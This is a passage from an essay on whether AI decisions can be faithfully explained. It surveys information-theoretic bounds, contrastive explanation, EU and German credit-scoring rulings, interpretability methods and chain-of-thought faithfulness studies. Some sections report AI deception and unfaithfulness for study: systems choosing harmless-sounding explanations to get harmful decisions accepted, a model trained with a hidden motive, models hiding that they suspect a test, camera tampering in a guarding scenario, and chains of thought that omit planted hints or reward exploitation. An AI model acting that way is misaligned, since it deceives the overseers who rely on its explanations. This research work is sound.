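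The bound becomes large when an explanation has to cover an AI's whole behaviour. Suppose an AI knows the phone numbers of a million people, and each number is seven random digits. One number contains about 23 bits, so the bound for a question about one person is tiny. But if a single question lists all million names, a faithful explanation of how the AI answers it needs about 23 million bits, or 3.3 million characters. At 238 words a minute, the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite, reading it would take about 50 hours.

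A large language model stores far more than this. By their estimate, a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. Even a small model, with 7 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, would take 14 years to read. But the list of weights is only one faithful description of the model, and there may be a shorter one.

The phone book also shows that an explanation can leave out a lot of information and still work. "It looks up the name in a list" omits nearly all of those 23 million bits, yet it explains every answer the AI gives. Someone who memorised the whole list would know more phone numbers but would not understand the AI any better.

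Suzuki and Wang point out that one can count the AI's internal numbers as part of its output. The theorem could then require a long explanation for even a single refusal, because millions of these numbers may go into that decision. This would prove that no short explanation can reproduce all those numbers, but an applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants much less than that.

The theorem also depends on the environment being complex. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate this complexity in practice, and that their quadrilemma would not be a problem if a short program could do the AI's job. They hypothesize that no such program exists, and cite as evidence that computers wrote poor text until large language models arrived. This seems plausible for general conversation, which draws on a huge number of facts, but is less clear for narrower tasks.

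The constant matters too, and it depends partly on the length of the program that interprets explanations. If that program already contains a lot of background knowledge, the explanation can be shorter, much as a geologist needs less explanation of an earthquake than a child does. The theorem doesn't account for how long it takes to work out the consequences of an explanation, which Suzuki and Wang leave for future research.

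Some complexity hardly affects performance. In one constructed example, the environment's exact rule needs a very long description only because one output is slightly more likely, and another slightly less likely, than a simple rule predicts. An AI that follows the simple rule performs almost perfectly and has a short, completely faithful explanation. So accepting slightly worse performance can sometimes make the explanation far shorter.

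The theorem gives good reason to think that nobody can have a short and complete account of everything a very knowledgeable AI would do. It covers only complete faithfulness, so it sets no limit on explanations that are almost faithful. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Whether this is a problem depends on what people need the explanations for.

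### Explanations that leave things out on purpose

Many philosophers think that a good explanation has to leave most things out. Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. His taste for modern plays explained why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, and it didn't need to explain why he went out at all. A contrastive explanation cites a difference between what happened and the alternative, and it can ignore every cause the two share.

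Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this account into AI research with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people's questions are typically contrastive, and that people expect an explainer to select one or two causes of an event and rarely expect the complete cause.

The bank's answer that it would have approved the applicant with half the debt is contrastive in this sense. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an applicant would have received a loan if they had asked for $16,000 less, and adapts the method to AI systems that generate text and other content.

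Other philosophers defend explanations that include statements known to be false. According to Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. The textbook explanation treats the molecules as points that never hit one another, although real molecules collide constantly. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens argues that this idealisation is informative because it shows that the collisions make no difference to the law. Catherine Elgin calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods" in *True Enough* (2017). Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that idealisations are everywhere in science and help people with limited minds to grasp patterns in a complicated world.

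If they are right, much of physics would fail Yampolskiy's standard of 100% accuracy. A description of every molecule in a balloon would be more accurate than the textbook explanation, but it would show less clearly why the pressure rises.

However, physicists have good reason to trust their idealisation. They can compress a real gas until Boyle's law starts to fail, and find out when the size of the molecules begins to matter. Someone who gets a simplified account from an AI may have no comparable way to find out whether the missing parts matter.

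Yampolskiy also requires understanding to be complete, but in ordinary life it comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, develops a formal logic of these degrees. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around has some understanding of the orbit, even if it would not be enough in an astrophysics seminar. The logic also treats an explanation as weaker when it lists possible causes without saying which was the actual one. For example, "lightning, arson, a campfire or a faulty power line" explains a forest fire less well than naming the one that started it. A bank that blames a refusal on "your credit history or other factors" gives this weaker kind of explanation.

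### What a court required

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how much an explanation may leave out. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the company had arrived at the assessment. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

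Scholars had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to an explanation. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), some scholars thought that the law's other rights, taken together, required explanations in practice. The Court confirmed that the right exists, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

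An expert appointed by the Vienna court hearing the case had said that the company must disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula and the value it gave her on each factor. The Court of Justice ruled instead that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data went into the decision. It said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a contrastive explanation. They added that the complexity of the process does not excuse a company from explaining it.

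So the Court, like Yampolskiy, rejected the full account as an explanation, but it did not conclude that explanation was impossible. It asked for an account that leaves out most of the calculation but still describes the real process.

The case also shows why the words "actually applied" matter. The company gave the customer information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good. Yet the assessment that led to the refusal was that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts. The Court of Justice held that if the two results did differ, the company had to explain the difference.

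The customer could notice this mismatch because she knew the outcome. If the mismatch were less obvious, someone would have to compare the explanation with the process. The Vienna court's expert proposed that the company also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account against other cases. The Court of Justice ruled that if a company claims the material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

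In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court ruled on similar claims against SCHUFA, a credit bureau. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges rejected the bureau's general trade secrecy defence and held that it must explain how it weighs each type of data.

These rulings show that a legal system can work with incomplete explanations, at least for credit scores. If there is a dispute, an expert or a judge can examine the full process behind the short explanation. If Yampolskiy is right that no human can grasp the full account of a superintelligence's decision, people would need some way to check the short explanation other than reading the full account.

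### Who chooses what to leave out

Contrastive explanation and idealisation both work well when whoever simplifies is honest. A dishonest system can pick a harmless-sounding account from the many that fit its decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this problem the "unfairness of explainability". It is the strongest reply to the view that omissions do no harm, because it depends only on the simplifier having a choice of accounts, and not on a demand that explanations be complete.

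Brcic and Yampolskiy's theorem also covers "malignant gain", the reward a decision-maker gets when the checker accepts a harmful decision. This gain grows as the decision-maker learns more about the reward, the explainer and the checker. A system that knew nothing about any of them could do no better than guess. But developers train AI systems to solve particular problems and to suit explanations to their readers, and that training supplies the knowledge a deceiver needs. The same training could therefore improve both explanations and deception.

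A system that explains its own decisions is in the best position to deceive, because it can choose the decision and the explanation together. If a separate system writes the explanation, the decision-maker controls only the decision and has to predict both what the explainer will write and how the checker will respond. This makes deception harder, but Brcic and Yampolskiy expect a system with good enough models of both to succeed anyway.

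The checker may, however, be able to test an explanation on many decisions, and a false account that fits one may not fit the next. Suppose a bank describes its network with a simple rule that gives a different answer from the network for 5% of applicants. A regulator who runs both on 100 applicants chosen at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one disagreement. If the rule and the network differ for only one applicant in a thousand, the chance falls below 10%. Random tests can therefore easily miss rare falsehoods, and a superintelligence that could recognise a test might behave differently during it.

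A dishonest bank may not need to lie. In the earlier mortgage example, each of 98 features subtracts 0.06 from the applicant's score. Suppose one of them is her religion. The applicant who scored −0.88 would still have scored only −0.82 without that deduction, so her religion did not decide the outcome. An explanation that omits it can still fairly explain why the bank refused her.

A second applicant's income earns 3.85 points instead of 3, so her total is −0.03. If any one of the 98 deductions were removed, her total would be +0.03 and the bank would approve her. The bank can therefore give her 98 different true explanations that say "you would have been approved but for this". Only one mentions her religion. The bank can choose any of the other 97, and no test will show that it is false.

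A regulator could still expose the bank by asking instead whether the decision would change if the network ignored religion. The standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would also help, because the bank would have to tell the applicant which of her data it had used.

An omission is harmless if the missing detail would not change the answer to the question people need to ask. Leaving the religion deduction out of the first applicant's explanation does no harm, but it would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether the bank discriminates. Omission is dangerous when the system chooses both the question and what to leave out, benefits if people accept the answer, and faces no independent check. A bank's regulator knows to ask about religion, but people overseeing a superintelligence might not know which question would reveal the problem.

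## Interpretability experiments on what an explanation leaves out

People who cannot follow a network's full calculation may still be able to measure how much a short explanation of it leaves out. Interpretability researchers try to do this by writing a simplified account of how the network reaches an answer and testing how well that account predicts the network's behavior. They reply to Yampolskiy that explanations do lose information, but that better methods can reduce the loss.

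In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, so interpretability methods have to improve at least as fast as the models.

### Extracting features

When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers often don't stand for single concepts, because one artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

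A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to undo this mixing. Researchers run a lot of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. The autoencoder converts each list of activations into scores for a larger set of "features", sets all but the highest few scores to zero, and rebuilds an approximation of the original list from the remaining features. Training makes this approximation as close as possible. For the open model Llama-3.1-8B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, of which only 64 are active for any one token. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it.

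Many features have a clear meaning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they kept it highly active, the model described itself as the bridge.

To measure what the features leave out, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders recovered between 98% and 99.7% of the model's performance, where 100% means no loss and 0% means the model does as badly as if the activations had been deleted. Deleting them does so much damage that even a 1% loss on this scale can matter. For example, if deletion raised the log perplexity from 3 bits per token to 13, an autoencoder that recovered 99% of the difference would still leave the model at 3.1 bits.

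A loss of that size can have a large effect in practice. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then the company's leading model. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The researchers expected that faithfully describing such a capable model would take a very large number of features.

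An autoencoder can also rebuild activations well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. One popular design accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another design found 99.9% of them. In a harder test, where some features were much more common than others, the best design found 43% and the rest found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is a problem for safety, because a dangerous behaviour may depend on a rare feature.

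A high score can also mislead when most of the variation lies along a single direction that has little to do with the text's content. If that direction accounts for 90% of the variation, an autoencoder that captures it perfectly, but only half of everything else, scores 95%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also reports a score that excludes the strongest direction.

### Tracing one answer

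Features show what a model represents but not how it gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to show the steps in between for one answer at a time.

Researchers first train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but takes in the input to part of the model and predicts that part's output from a few active features. They then replace the original parts with the transcoder to produce a replacement model. For a particular prompt, they add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce the original, so that the final output matches exactly. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With these fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features and error nodes, and software can calculate every contribution.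 Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the software removes the weak ones. Researchers then label the remaining features and group them by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. To test the longer path, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". This explanation is short and easy to understand, and the experiment is good evidence that it is faithful to the part of the computation it describes.

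Ameisen and colleagues found that, without error nodes, the best replacement for a small research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They had left out prompts that were very easy for the model, which made the test harder.

Each graph also has two scores. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from features rather than error nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt through features alone. The replacement score is usually lower because errors accumulate across steps. If each of three steps gets 80% of its input from features, only about 51% of the influence passes through features at every step. One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

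Simplifying a graph so that people can read it makes it even less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Yampolskiy's dilemma predicts this pattern, but the loss is gradual, and the researchers can measure it.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

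Some of the failures leave out the most interesting part of the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. That step depended on attention, which the method copies without explaining. Anthropic researchers later extended the graphs to attention, which let them check some of their earlier guesses.

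Another failure matters more for safety. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capitals, the model refused, but the researchers could not trace why because nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes. Their tools are trained on typical text and work worst on unusual inputs, which are also the inputs an attacker would choose.

By 2026, others had reproduced the method on small open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports average scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) raises doubts about whether the features belong to the model. In the later layers of 13 transcoders, roughly half the active features closely matched a single neuron of the original model. The remaining features varied more between training runs, and their effects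 matched the original calculation less well. Many of them still had clear meanings, so a feature that people find easy to label may reflect the tool more than the model.

How well a simplified account matches a model also depends on which outputs researchers compare. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the model's most likely outputs. An account based on that part could accurately describe what the model usually does and still miss a rare failure.

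### A test with proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the trade-off between short and accurate accounts more strictly in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 versions of a very small network to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then tried to prove how accurate each one was, using as little calculation as possible.

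They first worked out that each network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 60 gets about 40 times as much as 57. The copying is reliable except for numbers below about 7, and this exception affects only one input in several thousand. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The longest proof uses none of this and checks all 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use what the researchers learned to group inputs together, and assume the worst case for anything the researchers did not understand. In the table, "unexplained dimensions" is the count of numbers that someone who accepted the researchers' explanation would still have to fill in by observation.

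| Proof | Calculation steps | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Use the network's basic structure | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Use the detailed account | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| The same, without one insight | about 2 million | 34.9% | about 8,000 |

The first simplification cut the calculation by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next made the proof 16 times shorter and lowered the guarantee by another 25 points. The last two rows show how understanding the network helped. The researchers knew that parts of the calculation barely vary with some of the inputs, and using this fact doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of calculation. The guarantees were also higher for networks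 that fitted the researchers' simplified account more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

None of the shorter proofs reached 99.92%, as the dilemma would suggest. But an explanation whose proof guarantees only 70% accuracy can be right much more often than that. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" describes almost everything these networks do, and it is easy to understand. The guarantee is low because a proof has to rule out every way small irregularities could combine to spoil the answer. When Gross and colleagues simplified three parts of the network separately and assumed the errors would combine in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small.

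According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the same method can grade explanations from any source, because a more accurate explanation should give a better guarantee and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. The experiment used a single-layer network and a task people already understood. It shows that researchers can measure the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity exactly, but it gives little idea of how severe the trade-off would be for a large language model.

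### Networks trained to be easier to read

Researchers can train a network to be easier to explain, instead of trying to explain an ordinary one after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This makes it easier to find the "circuit" for a task, the part of the network that can do the task by itself.

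One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects an opening mark, and another records whether it was single or double. An attention step then copies the type from the opening mark to the end. A person can read this circuit almost like a short program.

Across the tasks in the study, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which shows that the model depended on it. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so they too had to trade simplicity for accuracy, but they gave up less simplicity for the same accuracy.

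*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers have a meaning of their own, far more than in an ordinary model.

The OpenAI researchers estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping larger models readable. They are therefore also training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two. If this works at scale, people could study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one, although they would have to check that the translation is faithful.

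### Whether stronger systems use alien concepts

All these methods rely on people recognising the concepts they find, but a superintelligence might use concepts that nobody recognises. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped to start this field, conjectured that interpretability rises and falls as models become more capable. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are harder because they are too limited to form clear concepts and use confused ones instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clear and familiar, but beyond that level they become increasingly alien.

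In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether larger models are easier to interpret. They showed people images that strongly activated one unit of a vision network and images that did not, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Units were no easier to interpret in larger networks or in networks trained on more data, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. This is evidence against the rising part of Olah's curve. But the study tested only single units, and a network could represent crisp concepts across many units.

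Results for language models are mixed. Ameisen and colleagues found richer and more abstract features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in their small research model, but they captured less of the larger model. Their best transcoder for the small model used 10 million features and missed about 11.5% of the variation. For Haiku, they used 30 million and missed 21.7%. The concepts in Haiku were still recognisable, but there were more to keep track of, because nearly three times as many features were active for each token.

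In Google's Gemma family of models, the share of late-layer transcoder features that match a single neuron rises from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute such a rise to the larger models having more neurons while the number of features stays the same. If they are right, the rise is not evidence that neurons become clearer with scale.

A model can also use familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9. Few people add this way, but the method can be explained in a paragraph.

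Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small, changing set of unspoken words inside its models that name the concepts they are reasoning with. Researchers found this set by looking for internal states that the model could put into words. This method may favour familiar concepts, since a concept that has no word would be easy to miss.

### Learning a machine's concepts

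If a machine has a useful concept that people lack, people might be able to learn it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing new words for such concepts. Researchers add a word to a model's vocabulary and use examples of the concept to train only the numbers that represent the word. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a word for what the machine counts as a "good" answer, which may differ slightly from what people mean by "good". People could then use the word when talking to the model and ask about it.

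A follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), tested this on concepts that people already have, such as flattery and wrong answers. The new words changed the model's behaviour as intended, and the model could describe what they meant. The researchers checked these descriptions by giving them to the model in place of the new words and seeing whether they had the same effect. Some descriptions worked even though they contained words that people would not connect with the concept. This suggests that an explanation can be accurate for the model without meaning the same thing to a human reader.

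Kim and colleagues want models to teach more actively. They argue that a language model could, like a good tutor, infer what a student already knows and choose the next step accordingly. They imagine a chess program that can talk, building on earlier work in which grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then set puzzles and answer questions until the player had grasped a new concept.

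This would address Yampolskiy's point about human limits more directly than a better diagram would, because people can often learn gradually what they could not take in at once. But Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may leave out important behaviour, and that the method is a poor fit for a deceptive model. They suggest questioning a model while altering its internal workings, so that a false explanation would have to stay consistent with what the alterations reveal.

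Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also raise the philosophical question of what it means for an internal state to stand for a concept. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's 1,280 neurons and roughly 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the calculation. She still cannot see what makes 550 an assessment of her credit rather than of something else.

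Cappelen and Dever argue that the score is about credit mostly because of facts outside the network, in particular the history that led the network to produce it. That history includes training on the judgements of human credit assessors. With other training data, the same program might have learned to assess people's politics. Philosophers call this view externalism. Cappelen and Dever think existing versions of it rely too much on features of human beings, and they adapt these versions to machines, whose histories and abilities differ from ours.

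If they are right, nobody can read a network's concepts from its weights alone. Interpretability researchers partly allow for this by labeling a feature from the text that activates it, but the text can fit more than one label. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5. Tests on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 showed that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct the mistake because they could test every such addition. They expect labels for vaguer concepts, such as the many subtly different kinds of refusal, to be much less reliable.

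### Complete understanding and useful understanding

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop expecting to reduce large networks to simple mechanisms. A leading model takes up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone can compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Yampolskiy makes a similar argument from compression, but Hendrycks and Hiscott draw a different conclusion. They recommend looking for large-scale patterns in a network's activity and learning to control them, much as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule and psychologists study people without tracking every neuron.

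Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind made a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), setting aside the goal of almost complete reverse engineering. They propose starting from a specific safety problem, choosing a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest method first. Earlier that year, the team had found that a simple statistical classifier applied directly to a model's activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoders.

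Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate approaches, and Anthropic also describes a shift from mapping mechanisms towards applying its methods to real models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one example, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation into ordinary text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The text accounts for about 75% of the variation in the activations, and an outside test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached 70% on the open model Qwen with a fifth of the data.

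The method has some use despite the missing quarter. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an auditor to find it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% with other tools. In 16% of runs of one safety evaluation, the explanations also suggested that Claude suspected a test, although it never mentioned this in its answers. In ordinary use, the figure was below 1%.

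But these explanations can be wrong. They sometimes mention phrases that do not appear in the text the model was reading. Readers can catch these mistakes by looking at the text, but they cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them in other ways. The reward could also fail to penalize some errors, because the second model can learn to ignore a false sentence that appears in every explanation.

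These results support Nanda's view that partial understanding can help with a particular task. They don't fully answer Yampolskiy, since the auditor missed the hidden motive at least 85% of the time. How much understanding is enough depends on the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that people deciding whether to deploy a system should show that each simplification they rely on is "true enough" for that decision, list what they don't understand, and say whether it matters. This is practical when people can tell what an unexplained part might affect. The error nodes in an attribution graph mark where the explanation is incomplete without showing what is missing.

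### Explanations for machines to use

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, doesn't require people to understand the explanation. It is looking for formal explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can find and use, even if they are far too long for anyone to read. The Center funded the experiment with compact proofs, and its own approach tries to avoid the accumulating errors that made those proofs' guarantees so weak.

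The main idea, the "heuristic argument", comes from *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. A heuristic argument produces an estimate by treating quantities as unrelated, and the estimate is revised if someone finds a reason to think they are related. A proof, by contrast, has to allow for the worst case of anything unknown. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. In the worst case, they all point the same way and the total error is 1. If they are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.1, and this is the heuristic estimate unless there is evidence that the errors are connected. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, the estimate can be wrong.

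The Center hopes to use these explanations to notice when a system behaves normally for an abnormal reason. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and people check on the diamond through a camera. During training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Later, the AI takes an action after which the camera would still show the diamond, but only because someone had tampered with the camera. People watching couldn't tell the difference from the picture, but a program with a formal explanation of the normal case could detect that the explanation no longer accounts for the picture, and raise an alarm.

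This would get around the third premise of Yampolskiy's argument, because no human would have to grasp the full account. It would also avoid the problem of alien concepts, since the program would not need to name what it found. But the 2022 paper poses, and does not solve, the problem of finding a good general method for such estimates. Even with a method, the alarm would only mean that something had changed since training. People would still need to know that the system had behaved well for good reasons during training, and to decide what to do about an alarm whose cause they might not understand.

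## Experiments on models' accounts of their own reasons

People can also ask a language model for its reasons. Yampolskiy holds that an advanced AI would be unable to explain some of its decisions accurately, and researchers have tested how accurately existing models explain theirs. To tell whether a model's answer is faithful, they need to know the real reason from another source, so in most of these experiments they plant the reason themselves.

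### Planted hints

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering it. If this text included everything that influenced the answer, people could oversee a model by reading it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a snippet of grading code that contained an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

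Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions were not just a result of brevity. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

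Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with downloadable weights. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was more lenient, so the higher score doesn't show that the model improved.

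The figures also depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method counted any chain of thought with certain keywords as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
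|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question gives the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most in the case of the professor's opinion. A model's explanation might mention the opinion and then give other grounds for the same answer, as if the opinion had made no difference. Someone who only checked for a mention would count that explanation as faithful.

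By a rough keyword count, an average of 87.5% of the models' chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. However, the models were prompted to select one option, so they had little reason to list what had influenced them.

Yampolskiy expects the unexplained share to grow with intelligence, but Young's results show no sign of this. The six models that answered the most questions correctly without hints acknowledged hints 78% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the other six. The number of weights made almost no difference. None of these models is close to superintelligence, though, and the trend might not continue. The trend is also getting harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show them only summaries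 of the newest models' chains of thought.

Hints that point to wrong answers may make models look more faithful than they are. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models can also give unfaithful reasons without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

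Each planted hint can be stated in a sentence, so the experiments show that particular models often leave out a reason they could easily have given. They do not test Yampolskiy's main case, in which the real reason is too complicated to state.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

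One path in the attribution graph estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other path determines that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, and neither path carries a 1.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written. It had no such guide for doing arithmetic "in its head", so it developed its own method, which did not have to match the explanation.

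The true explanation takes only a few sentences and a child could follow it, so complexity does not account for the false one. The case is a good reason to distrust what models say about themselves, but it is not an example of a decision that nobody can explain.

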